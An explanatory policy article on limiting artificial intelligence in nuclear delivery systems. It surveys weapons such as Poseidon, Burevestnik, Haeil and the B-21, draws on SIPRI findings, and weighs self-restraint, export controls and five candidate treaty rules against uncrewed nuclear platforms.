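# Limiting AI in nuclear delivery systems: self-restraint, export controls and arms control

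## Nuclear delivery systems and the AI in them

A nuclear delivery system is whatever carries a nuclear warhead to its target, together with the aircraft, ship, submarine or launcher that releases it. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) found that all nine have shown interest in using advanced artificial intelligence in their armed forces. Russia and North Korea are developing uncrewed nuclear weapons that travel underwater for days, and the newest American bomber is designed to allow flight without a crew. Diplomats, officers and scholars now argue over whether states should limit the software in such systems or ban some of the systems.

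Proposals to limit AI in nuclear delivery systems fall into three groups. Under self-restraint, a state limits its own forces without waiting for others to act. Under export controls, states that have a technology refuse to sell it to buyers who might build it into such a system. Under arms control, two or more states bind one another to a limit, usually by treaty and usually with some way to check compliance. Some analysts would set no limit.

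Whether a machine may decide to launch is a separate question from whether the delivery system uses AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Saalman (2026) recounts in the SIPRI survey *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. Their affirmation does not cover AI in the weapon itself. A missile can steer itself to a city after a president has ordered the launch, and a bomber with a full crew could carry out an order that came from a computer.

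### The basic terms

Russia's defence ministry announced on 28 October 2026 that the submarine *Generalissimo Suvorov* had fired a Bulava ballistic missile from the Sea of Okhotsk towards a test range near the White Sea, according to Cook in *Putin Test Fires Nuclear-Capable Missile Amid Dispute Over NATO Phone Call*. The Bulava is a delivery vehicle, the part that flies or travels underwater to the target and does not return. The submarine is a platform, which carries delivery vehicles (up to 16 Bulavas in this class) and can normally return to port.

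Every delivery vehicle is uncrewed, since nobody rides on a missile or a torpedo, so the word "uncrewed" distinguishes one system from another only when it describes the platform. It also doesn't indicate whether a remote operator steers the vehicle by radio or the vehicle's own software does.

Some delivery vehicles and platforms are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An opponent who sees one approaching on radar cannot tell which kind it is carrying. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and systems that warn of an attack, decide on the use of nuclear weapons and pass on the orders.

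Cook describes the Bulava and its submarines as a force for deterring a nuclear strike on Russia, or for striking back after one. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is a second-strike capability, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let *N* be the number of warheads a state has, *s* the share that survives the enemy's first blow, and *p* the share of the survivors that gets through the enemy's defences. The number that arrives is

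*R* = *N* × *s* × *p*.

In an invented example, a state has 200 warheads, half of them survive an attack and 80 per cent of those get through, so *R* is 80. If the enemy learns to find submarines and mobile launchers, and only a tenth of the warheads survive, *R* drops to 16. A government that fears such a drop can build more warheads, seek delivery vehicles that no defence can stop, or plan to fire before the enemy's weapons land. Strategic stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. AI can affect *s* through sensors that find the other side's weapons, and *p* through guidance that gets a weapon past the defences.

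### One mission, from order to detonation

The mission described here is American because, as Saalman found, the United States has published far more about AI in its nuclear forces than China or India has. A B-52H bomber takes off carrying the AGM-86B, a nuclear-armed cruise missile. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies through the air all the way to its target, whereas a ballistic missile burns its rocket motors for a few minutes, coasts through space and falls.

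Before anyone gives an order, satellites and ground radars watch for missile launches, and programs that follow rules written by engineers detect a launch and compute its trajectory. SIPRI notes that human operators then validate the result. If the president orders an attack, automated equipment transmits the order to the crews as a coded message, and the crews check the code. All of this belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so a limit on delivery systems alone would not cover it.

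Most mission planning is done long before a crisis. Planners choose the targets and use software to work out a route around known radars, a release point, and a timetable that keeps one warhead from destroying another on its way in. The ground crew then loads the plan into the missile as coordinates and strips of map. SIPRI lists assistance with rapid missile targeting among the established uses of rule-based AI. Newer tools may also be in use, as Saalman finds indications that the Air Force uses AI to analyse B-52H data for mission planning and resource allocation. A mistake at this stage is unusually harmful because every later step executes the stored plan.

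Bombers now fly towards their release points with inertial instruments, satellite navigation, an autopilot and a crew. Commanders can recall them by radio at any time before release. During the cold war, American bombers on such flights would turn back at a set line unless they received a further order to continue. An uncrewed bomber could follow the same procedure if its radio link held and its programmers had set it to turn back when it received no order.

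The attack cannot be recalled once the crew releases the missile. The United States leaves recall and self-destruct links out of its operational nuclear missiles because an enemy who learned to imitate the signal could disable them from the ground. The AGM-86B has a range of more than 2,400 km and flies at under 900 km/h, so it may fly for nearly three hours without human control. It navigates with gyroscopes and accelerometers and corrects its course against the terrain below.

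The missile evades defences mainly by its route. It flies low, behind hills where it can, along a path that planners drew around known radars. If the enemy has moved a radar onto that path, the missile flies on regardless. Software that detected the new radar and rerouted the missile would add a real capability, as would software that tracked an approaching interceptor and steered the missile away from it.

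Nuclear delivery rarely requires target recognition, because silos, airfields and ports don't move and their coordinates are enough. If the target can move, like a ship or a truck-mounted missile launcher, the weapon needs a sensor and software that can tell a launcher from a fuel tanker. Machine learning has become much better at this kind of recognition, but SIPRI's list of weaknesses in advanced AI includes two that matter here: a vision model may misidentify an object, and an adversary may manipulate the images it receives.

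Detonation follows simple logic. Once sensors in the warhead confirm the accelerations and flight time of a real launch, the firing circuit arms, and a fuze sets off the explosion at the preset height or on contact.

The longer a weapon travels alone, the more its software has to do. A ballistic missile's computer steers for a few minutes, and the warhead lands within about half an hour, whereas a nuclear torpedo travels for days.

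### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

The word "AI" in this debate covers programs that have little in common, and a ballistic missile with inertial guidance marks the simple end of the range. Its accelerometers measure the push of the rocket, *f*. The guidance computer adds gravity, *g*, from a stored model, and sums over time to get velocity and then position:

*v*(*t*) = *v*₀ + ∫(*f* + *g*) d*t*,  *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + ∫*v* d*t*.

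The guidance system steers until the missile has the velocity that will carry the warhead to the stored coordinates, then releases the warhead. This is fixed automation, in which the same inputs always give the same outputs and the target is set before launch. The American Minuteman III is an example, and Saalman judges that it is not programmed to learn or adapt. The submarine-launched Trident II also manoeuvres in flight to sight the stars, so that its instruments can correct the inertial position. She found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident either.

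Errors in inertial navigation grow with time. A gyroscope that drifts by a hundredth of a degree an hour adds about 1.1 km (a hundredth of a degree along the earth's surface) to the position error for each hour of travel. This matters little for a missile that steers for five minutes, but a cruise missile would be more than 3 km off after three hours, so it needs to check its position against an external reference.

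Terrain matching supplies the check. The missile carries a height map of selected patches along its route. Over each patch an altimeter takes a series of ground heights *h*₁ … *h*ₙ, and the computer compares them with the heights *m* that the map gives for each track *j* on which the missile might be:

*D*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ |*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢⱼ|.

The computer takes the track with the smallest *D* as the true one. Suppose the altimeter reads 40, 55 and 90 metres. A track with stored heights of 42, 54 and 88 metres gives an average difference of 1.7 metres, and one with 60, 50 and 65 gives 16.7. The computer picks the first and corrects course. The missile can fairly be called autonomous, since it has changed its path based on what it sensed, with no human involved. But it has not learned anything. Engineers wrote the rule, and they can trace every correction back to it.

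In machine learning, a training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit large sets of examples, so programmers do not write the rules themselves. The finished model then applies those parameters to new data. According to SIPRI, some models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment, which matters for weapons because a model that keeps learning may have changed since engineers tested it. A model with fixed parameters can give the same answer to the same input, so engineers can test it, though they may be unable to explain the answer. Both kinds of model become harder to explain as the number of parameters grows.

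SIPRI counts older rule-based programs as AI, along with machine learning, and by that definition nuclear forces have used AI since the cold war. It is just as accurate to say that the Minuteman III has no AI if the term means only machine learning. A ban on "AI" in nuclear delivery would therefore cover guidance software that has been in service for decades under the first definition but not under the second.

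States may be slow to adopt machine learning in nuclear delivery systems. SIPRI reports that some experts expect the consequences of failure to keep nuclear forces on rule-based software. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry have named the opacity and poor controllability of current models as a major constraint on their use in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese defence experts have voiced similar doubts about military AI in general. These judgements date from 2021 to 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. Training data on real nuclear crises is still scarce because there have been few such crises, but this mainly affects software that advises commanders. A guidance system can learn from test flights, simulations and satellite images, so scarce data is a weaker reason for caution with delivery vehicles than with NC3.

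### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. It is about 20 metres long and up to two metres across, with an estimated top speed of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 km/h), according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek report that draws on the London *Telegraph*, gives a range of more than 9,600 km and a maximum depth of perhaps 1,000 metres. Travelling 9,600 km at top speed would take 74 to 87 hours.

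President Vladimir Putin announced on 29 October 2025 that a test that week had succeeded and that Poseidon's nuclear engine had started "for the first time" (TRT World, *Putin*, 2025). Testing continues a year later, probably from the research submarine *Belgorod*, the military expert Dmitry Kornev told *Izvestia*, according to 凤凰网. The *Khabarovsk*, the submarine Russia built to carry Poseidon in service, left Severodvinsk for its first sea trials on 16 or 17 August 2026. It can reportedly carry up to six Poseidons. The navy may receive it within a year or two, and experts cited by 凤凰网 expect the first patrols before 2030. Forecasts about Poseidon warrant some caution, because Putin said in February 2024 that it was about to complete its tests.

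The performance claims need the same care. Putin says that nothing can intercept the weapon. Dmitry Boltenkov, another expert who spoke to *Izvestia*, says that certain torpedoes might, with great luck. He and 凤凰网 also describe the weapon as hard to detect when it lies still or moves slowly. That is plausible, but a 20-metre object moving at 60 knots makes a great deal of noise, so the weapon is unlikely to be fast and stealthy at the same time.

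Poseidon's software is unknown. SIPRI calls it an autonomous underwater vehicle, and newspaper accounts use similar words, but none of them describes the guidance. Satellite navigation signals and ordinary radio do not reach a vehicle at depth, so Poseidon has to find its own way over three days and thousands of kilometres. At the drift rate in the example above, it would be 80 km or more off course by the end. Submarine instruments drift much less, and comparing sonar readings of the seabed with a stored map would correct the remaining error by the same method as terrain matching. None of this requires machine learning. Targeting a port would also require little image or object recognition, particularly if the warhead is as large as Putin implies when he ranks Poseidon's power above that of the Sarmat, Russia's heaviest missile.

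Boltenkov also claims that Poseidon can strike groups of enemy ships. Because ships move, the weapon would have to find and identify them by itself at the end of a long run, and machine learning is good at recognizing sonar signals. Boltenkov further claims that Poseidon can wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission on a signal. It would then be doing the job of a submarine, which makes it harder to distinguish the delivery vehicle from the platform. It would also need some way to receive a message under water, and the same receiver could accept an order to stop. It is not publicly known whether Russia has provided for that.

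Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile that also runs on a reactor. Putin announced it in 2018. Watson's *Putins neuer Marschflugkörper* reports that two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since worked out how the engine probably works. The missile is about 9.5 metres long, with a span of about 5.6 metres. Air enters at the front, picks up heat directly from the reactor and leaves at the back, producing thrust. No heat exchanger seems to separate the reactor from the air, so the exhaust may be radioactive. Because the missile has no chemical fuel to run out of, it could in theory fly for days.

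Its only recorded long flight was in October 2025. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that the missile had covered 14,000 km in about 15 hours, and Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to Focus.ua's *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"*. That is an average of about 933 km/h, which is consistent with the high subsonic speed that the MIT researchers expect. Gerasimov's claim is therefore one of the better-supported claims about Russia's new weapons.

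In August 2026 Russia seemed to be preparing to fly its Burevestnik cruise missile again. *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reported aircraft and ships in position around Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the tests take place. According to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which record flight data from missiles, had arrived there by 23 August, and an open-source analyst took this as a possible sign of a new test. Neither report records a launch. The programme moved to the archipelago after a 2019 explosion during tests near Nyonoksa, on the mainland, killed five specialists from the state nuclear company Rosatom.

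It is also unknown how much AI Burevestnik uses. Its fifteen-hour flight in October 2025 was too long for inertial guidance alone, so the missile must take fixes from satellites, stars or terrain. Older cruise and ballistic missiles already do this without machine learning. Putin claims that Burevestnik can get around missile defences. It could do so by following a stored route with a long detour, because early-warning radars and interceptors face the directions from which planners expect an attack, or by using onboard software that reacts to radars as it meets them. The October 2025 flight is consistent with either method.

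### Haeil and the B-21

North Korea's Haeil is an underwater drone with a much shorter range. According to Jeong's October 2026 newspaper column, *North Korea's underwater threat demands vigilance*, the state says that it tested the drone in 2023 and 2024, that the drone can carry a nuclear warhead, and that a version called Haeil-2 travelled 1,000 km in 71 hours and 6 minutes. Those figures imply a speed of 14 km/h (under eight knots), about an eighth of the speed Russian sources give for Poseidon. South Korean ports lie well within 1,000 km of North Korea's coast. The drone appeared in a parade in Pyongyang in July 2023, but Jeong lists no tests after 2024, so it is hard to say whether the weapon is in service or its development has stalled.

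SIPRI reports that in August 2024 Kim Jong Un urged his engineers to incorporate AI into nuclear torpedoes and other uncrewed underwater vehicles under development. Few leaders have publicly asked for AI in a nuclear delivery vehicle. His remark is good evidence of what he wants, but it doesn't show what the engineers have built. A drone can travel slowly along a coast for three days without AI, using a compass, a speed log and a depth gauge, though not very accurately.

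The B-21 Raider is a long-range American bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. It first flew in November 2023, and the Pentagon approved low-rate production soon afterwards. SIPRI says the design allows the bomber to operate with or without a crew, alongside other crewed and uncrewed aircraft. This is not evidence that the Air Force has flown a B-21 without a crew or intends to send an uncrewed one on a nuclear mission.

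An uncrewed B-21 would not need machine learning to fly. Autopilots have handled take-off, cruise and landing for years, and a remote crew could make the remaining decisions for as long as the radio link lasted. But radio links could not be counted on in a nuclear war. If the link failed, software would have to decide, as a crew does now, whether to hold or continue, whether to accept a late recall, and which other route to take when a defence appears. The same problem would arise with less at stake on an uncrewed conventional mission, and the aircraft would be the same because the B-21 is dual-capable.

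### Chinese, Indian and American systems in SIPRI's survey

In a February 2026 survey, Saalman examined the nuclear delivery systems of China, India and the United States one by one to identify which functions AI serves in each. She used official documents and, because these are limited for China and India, also technical journals, industry material and news reports. The table sorts some of her findings by the strength of the evidence.

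| System | Nuclear role | AI function | Evidence in Saalman |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: DF-26 ballistic missile | Dual-capable | Pattern recognition against moving ships | Inferred from what AI could add |
| China: hypersonic glide vehicles | Nuclear or conventional payload | Manoeuvre, avoidance of interceptors | Inferred |
| China: CJ-10 cruise missile | Reportedly dual-capable | Manoeuvre, targeting, stealth | Inferred |
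| China: H-6N and H-20 bombers | Nuclear-capable | Decision aids, fusion of sensor data | Inferred |
| China: JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles | Nuclear | None | Absent from Chinese discussion of AI |
| India: Agni and Prithvi missiles | Nuclear-capable | Manufacturing | Statement by a laboratory director, February 2025 |
| India: Rafale F3-R fighter | Nuclear-capable | Fast processing of airborne images | Industry and press reports |
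| India: Ghatak uncrewed combat aircraft | None defined | Autonomous flight | In development |
| United States: B-52H bomber | Dual-capable | Maintenance, planning, sensor pods | Air Force and trade reports |
| United States: XQ-58A uncrewed combat aircraft | None; has flown with the nuclear-capable F-15E | AI agents flew the aircraft | Air Force reports |

The best-documented uses of AI are outside the weapon itself. India's missile laboratory uses AI to streamline production, which may make Agni missiles cheaper or more reliable but does not put AI in them. Saalman adds that the multiple warheads India is fitting to its longer-range missiles probably do not use AI. Drones collect data on the B-52H's surface to speed up maintenance, and the Rafale's processor helps the crew interpret images. A rule against machine learning in guidance or targeting would not affect most of these uses.

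A limit would constrain the Chinese entries most, but the evidence for them is mostly inference. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates, then glides and turns through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Saalman reasons that a vehicle with so much room to manoeuvre is a prime candidate for AI control. That is a reasonable guess about where China will go, but thin evidence of what it has now. She cites work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy on AI that predicts the course of glide vehicles, but such predictions are useful for intercepting a vehicle and aren't evidence of software inside it. She is firmer in her executive summary, where she writes that China has integrated precision guidance and manoeuvrability into the DF-26 and its glide vehicles. Her sources support the more cautious wording in the body of the paper, where AI "has the potential"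 to improve guidance and "would" help the DF-26 to hit ships.

The DF-26 is still worth watching because it is dual-capable and can threaten ships as well as fixed bases. A ship can travel several kilometres while the missile is in the air, so final guidance needs some way to recognise the target, whether by matching a radar echo to a simple template or with a trained network. If China develops a trained seeker for the conventional anti-ship role, the nuclear version could share it, and an outside observer would have little chance of telling whether it did.

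Her American material contains the clearest case of learned software controlling an aircraft. AI agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory have piloted the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, in formation with the F-15E, a crewed fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. The Valkyrie has no nuclear role. Saalman suggests that such tests may point towards future nuclear missions, though the more immediate use is as an escort that jams radars or draws fire so that a nuclear-armed aircraft gets through. Such an escort would raise *p* in the formula above without carrying a warhead.

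This account leaves out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. These surveys do not document AI in the delivery systems of France, Britain or Israel. For Pakistan, SIPRI mentions an air force research centre that reportedly works on machine learning, but it found no reliable information on whether any of that work concerns nuclear delivery.

### Conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces

A conventional drone can make nuclear war more likely if it endangers the other side's second-strike capability, and the machine learning in these drones is much easier to document. In 2024 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a system for detecting underwater threats. They had built it in a year by adding commercial machine learning to existing uncrewed underwater vehicles. Australia, Britain and the United States are studying how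 AI could use sonar data to track Chinese submarines faster, SIPRI reports, and China's navy has invested in an uncrewed vehicle for hunting submarines. Each of these programmes could reduce *s*, the share of a force that would survive a first strike.

Some analysts Saalman cites believe that China intends to station uncrewed vehicles at maritime chokepoints, where they would work with crewed ships, expose an adversary's positions and even ram targets. She also points to a Chinese contractor's survey vehicle, whose side-scanning sonar could find an adversary's undersea forces in a crisis. She worries that a collision between an Indian underwater drone and a Chinese or Pakistani vessel in the Indian Ocean could escalate, whether or not it was intended.

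Uncrewed vessels are acquiring the means to find submarines and to sink them, though these are still separate jobs. In mid-September 2026 the Royal Navy fired an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo from the *Excalibur*, a British uncrewed submarine (Barrett, 2026, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*). The Mk 48 carries a conventional warhead, and the US Navy uses it against surface ships and submarines, including ballistic missile submarines.

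## The case for a treaty banning uncrewed nuclear delivery

An uncrewed bomber or submarine could carry a live nuclear weapon for days before anyone decided to attack, whereas a missile is launched only after that decision. The case for a ban rests mainly on the risk that, during those days, the platform might crash, stray, fall into enemy hands or look like the start of an attack. Nobody would be aboard to notice a fault or question a mistaken order. Supporters want a binding treaty because one such accident could start a nuclear war, and a government can drop a pledge when it becomes inconvenient.

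These premises come from works with rather different aims. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, make the fullest argument about accidents, as part of a wider study of autonomy and nuclear stability. Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* calls on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to lead talks among the nuclear-armed states on banning research and development of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, backed by enforceable prohibitions. His address, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, concerns command systems and targeting more than the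 vehicles that carry warheads.

*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the plainest proposal for a ban on uncrewed carriers. Under it, the United States and China would agree not to use "uncrewed ships, aircraft, or undersea vessels to carry, deploy, or employ nuclear weapons". But the report favors confidence-building measures over arms control, because it says large-scale deployment of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is probably inevitable. Confidence-building measures are rules of conduct that need not take the form of a treaty.

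### Weapons on patrol

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government that sends an uncrewed platform on patrol with a nuclear weapon has effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a radio link and the onboard software. This is slightly overstated, because a remote crew could hold the codes that unlock the weapon, and the software could not then release it alone. But the government would still depend on the link and the software to control where the weapon goes.

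States might accept that risk because uncrewed bombers could stay in the air longer, where they are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than on a runway. Horowitz and colleagues note that B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft had managed 80 and could stay up for several days with refuelling. A poorer nuclear-armed state might also see a drone as a cheap long-range bomber. Officials have mentioned possible Russian and Chinese systems, but their remarks are not evidence that either country has a programme. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. *US Envoy Warns China 'Looking At' New Nuclear Technologies*, in Techlife News, reports that the American ambassador Robert Wood said China was considering naval and aerial autonomous nuclear systems but had not developed them.

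More hours in the air also mean more crashes. If a state keeps *k* aircraft aloft at all times and loses *r* of them per flight hour, it should expect to lose

*L* = 8,760 × *k* × *r*

aircraft a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. With ten aircraft and an invented rate of one loss per 100,000 hours, *L* is 0.88, or nearly one nuclear-armed aircraft a year.

The United States tried something similar with crewed aircraft. Through much of the 1960s it kept B-52s in the air with live hydrogen bombs. On 17 January 1966 one of them collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died and four bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took about eighty days to recover the one that landed in the sea. On 21 January 1968 the crew of another B-52 abandoned their burning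 aircraft near Thule air base in Greenland, and it crashed on the sea ice with four more bombs. The United States then ended the armed flights. It acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

Crews do not prevent crashes, so the argument about patrols applies to crewed bombers as well. Supporters of a ban need to make the narrower claim that a state is more likely to lose an uncrewed bomber than a crewed one, or that losing an uncrewed one would be worse.

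Some evidence suggests that losses would be more likely. A 2014 *Washington Post* investigation counted more than 400 large American military drones that had crashed in major accidents since 2001. Most were much cheaper than a bomber and had fewer backup systems, so the count doesn't give a crash rate for an uncrewed B-21, but it does show what happens when an air force accepts more risk because nobody is aboard. An opponent may accept more risk too. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed in international waters. CNAS describes uncrewed systems as lower-stakes platforms that may even help to contain a crisis, because a state can lose one without losing people. The same attitude becomes dangerous when the aircraft is carrying a nuclear weapon, especially if the attacker doesn't know it.

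The evidence that losing an uncrewed bomber would be worse than losing a crewed one comes from a single case. In 2011 an RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, came down in Iran, and the Iranian government acquired its technology. Iran claimed to have taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Whoever captured an uncrewed bomber might get an intact nuclear weapon. American bombs have coded locks, so the captor probably could not detonate it soon, but would have its design and plutonium.

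### Misdirection and misreading

An intruder could reach an uncrewed platform through its radio link or through the software that ground crews use to maintain it. Horowitz and colleagues accept that crewed aircraft are also full of vulnerable computers, but argue that a person aboard can pull a breaker or cut a critical system out of the circuit. Removing the radio link would close off one route for intruders, but the owner could then no longer recall the aircraft. In their worst case, which they consider less likely, an outsider hijacks one state's platform and uses it to attack another, and the two governments go to war over an attack neither ordered.

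An accident that involves no nuclear explosion could also start a war if the other side misread it. Suppose an uncrewed bomber loses its link near a border and its software steers it the wrong way. The other side's radar operators see a nuclear-capable aircraft approaching, and nobody answers the radio. CNAS proposes a signal that an uncrewed platform could send to show that its operators have lost control of it. The signal would help with real malfunctions, but an attacker could send it too.

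CNAS notes that few major wars have begun by accident, but considers the danger of one between the United States and China greater than that record suggests, because each side has a strong military reason to strike first once it believes an attack is coming. The B-52 that crashed near Thule had been watching an early-warning radar so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a fault. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a crash into the radar could have cut off contact with both the station and the aircraft, which would have looked from the United States like the first blow of a war. The aircraft came down on the ice instead. One accident could therefore start a nuclear war, but there are too few cases to estimate the probability.

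### Nobody aboard to object

Supporters of human control usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues report that his computer displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash of light. Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that were not available to the program. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds, as part of the pessimists' case, that engineers have very little real data on nuclear war for training a system to replace him.

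Petrov was in a bunker, though, so his case concerns NC3, and a crew on the bomber would have made no difference to it. A better example for this premise is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American destroyers were forcing to the surface with practice depth charges during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, the captain could not reach Moscow, thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped to talk him out of it. Other veterans dispute parts of the story.

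If Orlov is right, people aboard the submarine stopped a launch when the radio link had failed. But the captain had also come close to ordering that launch, after hours of heat, bad air and explosions. An uncrewed submarine would have had no frightened captain and would have followed whatever instruction its programmers had written for a lost link. If that instruction had been "return to port", the outcome would have been safer. A crew is most valuable in situations the programmers did not foresee, and some will arise on a patrol that lasts for weeks.

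### Why a pledge might not be enough

In October 2022 the American Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. This is a human-control pledge, a state's declaration that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A Lawfare article welcomes the pledge but expects it to last only as long as the circumstances in which it was made. In the article's imagined 2050, Russia and China have deployed autonomous missiles, and the Pentagon drops the pledge so that it can keep up with them.

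Kimball calls changeable national policies inadequate, and a declaration on military AI that the United States promoted to other governments illustrates the problem. The 2023 draft said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to nuclear employment, but the current published version omits that sentence. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 also has no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

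Pledges have held up better than this suggests. The United States repeated its promise in nearly the same words, under a different president, in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Binding agreements can also lapse, as New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, did in February 2026 with no successor. States also break agreements still in force. CNAS notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to rules for preventing incidents at sea, but Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s, although collisions became rarer. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they killed one another with clubs and fists rather than guns.

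A treaty therefore has limited advantages over a pledge. It usually requires a state to give some months' notice before leaving, and it defines the forbidden act in words both sides have accepted. CNAS seeks some of these benefits without a treaty. Its proposal would let either side suspend the rules for uncrewed systems at any time, except the rule on nuclear weapons. Because limits on AI are difficult to verify, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) instead recommends that states manage the risks through self-imposed limits.

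### Five candidate rules

A treaty would need a text, and "no AI in nuclear delivery" is too vague to be one. The proposals contain at least five different rules:

- A launch-order rule would forbid the launch of any nuclear weapon without a human order.
- A platform rule would forbid nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.
- A targeting rule would forbid a nuclear weapon to choose or change its own target after launch.
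- A software rule would forbid machine learning in stated functions of a nuclear delivery system, taken here to be guidance and targeting.
- A stand-off rule would keep uncrewed conventional systems away from an adversary's nuclear forces.

The table shows how each rule applies to five systems: a silo-based ballistic missile such as the Minuteman III, a cruise missile that steers by terrain matching, Russia's Poseidon torpedo, an uncrewed B-21 bomber, and a conventional drone that trails missile submarines.

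| Rule | Silo-based missile | Cruise missile | Poseidon | B-21 without a crew | Submarine-trailing drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-order | Allows | Allows | Allows if a human orders the attack | Allows if a human orders release | No effect |
| Platform | Bans if a silo counts as a platform | Bans if one-way craft count | Bans if one-way craft count | Bans when nuclear-armed | No effect |
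| Targeting | Allows | Allows | Bans only if it selects ships itself | Bans only if its weapons select targets | No effect |
| Software | Allows | Allows | Unclear, as its software is unknown | Depends on its software | No effect |
| Stand-off | No effect | No effect | No effect | Restricts conventional missions | Bans near submarines |

The launch-order rule has the widest support but would restrict delivery the least. It would allow all four nuclear systems in the table, and might even allow Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, Perimeter would have passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who would then have fired rockets that broadcast launch codes to the silos. An officer would still have given the last order, though accounts differ on how automatic the system was. The rule also doesn't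 define "launch" for an uncrewed bomber. A person might order the bomber to take off on Monday, and its software might release the weapon on Thursday. The text would have to require a human order at release.

The platform rule fits the accident argument best, since it removes the live weapon from the patrol. But a careless draft that banned nuclear weapons in "uncrewed launchers" would abolish the American land-based missile force, because Minuteman silos are unstaffed and their launch crews work in underground control centres several kilometres away. CNAS avoids this by listing only ships, aircraft and undersea vessels, but its wording raises a different problem, because a cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft and Poseidon is a pilotless undersea vessel.

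Lawfare's proposal has a similar problem. It would ban "nuclear weapons in which a human operator is not fully in control". Read literally, this would ban all American nuclear missiles, because they cannot be recalled after launch. That is surely not the intent. The article's two most extreme examples are a system that finds and attacks targets without human approval and one that independently fires at a target a human has entered. According to the article, neither is known to exist.

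A targeting rule comes nearer to that intention. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a weapon which selects its own target could widen a war or hit a third country, even if a human ordered the launch. The rule would allow a cruise missile to change its route, because its target coordinates stay the same. It would also allow Poseidon to attack a port. Whether it would allow Poseidon to attack a group of ships depends on how much the weapon decides for itself, and in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no evidence that it could select targets autonomously. Recognition and choice are hard to separate at sea. An officer who orders an attack on a particular aircraft carrier has chosen the target, even if the seeker must find it among its escorts. But if he orders an attack on "the largest ship in this area", the weapon makes part of the choice.

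This rule would need to cover default targets set before launch as well as choices made in flight, even for old ballistic missiles. Russia reportedly programmed missiles that it no longer aimed at the United States in peacetime to return to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan. People chose those targets years in advance, but the missile's program would restore them in an accidental launch. The rule would not address an uncrewed bomber that crashes with its target list unchanged.

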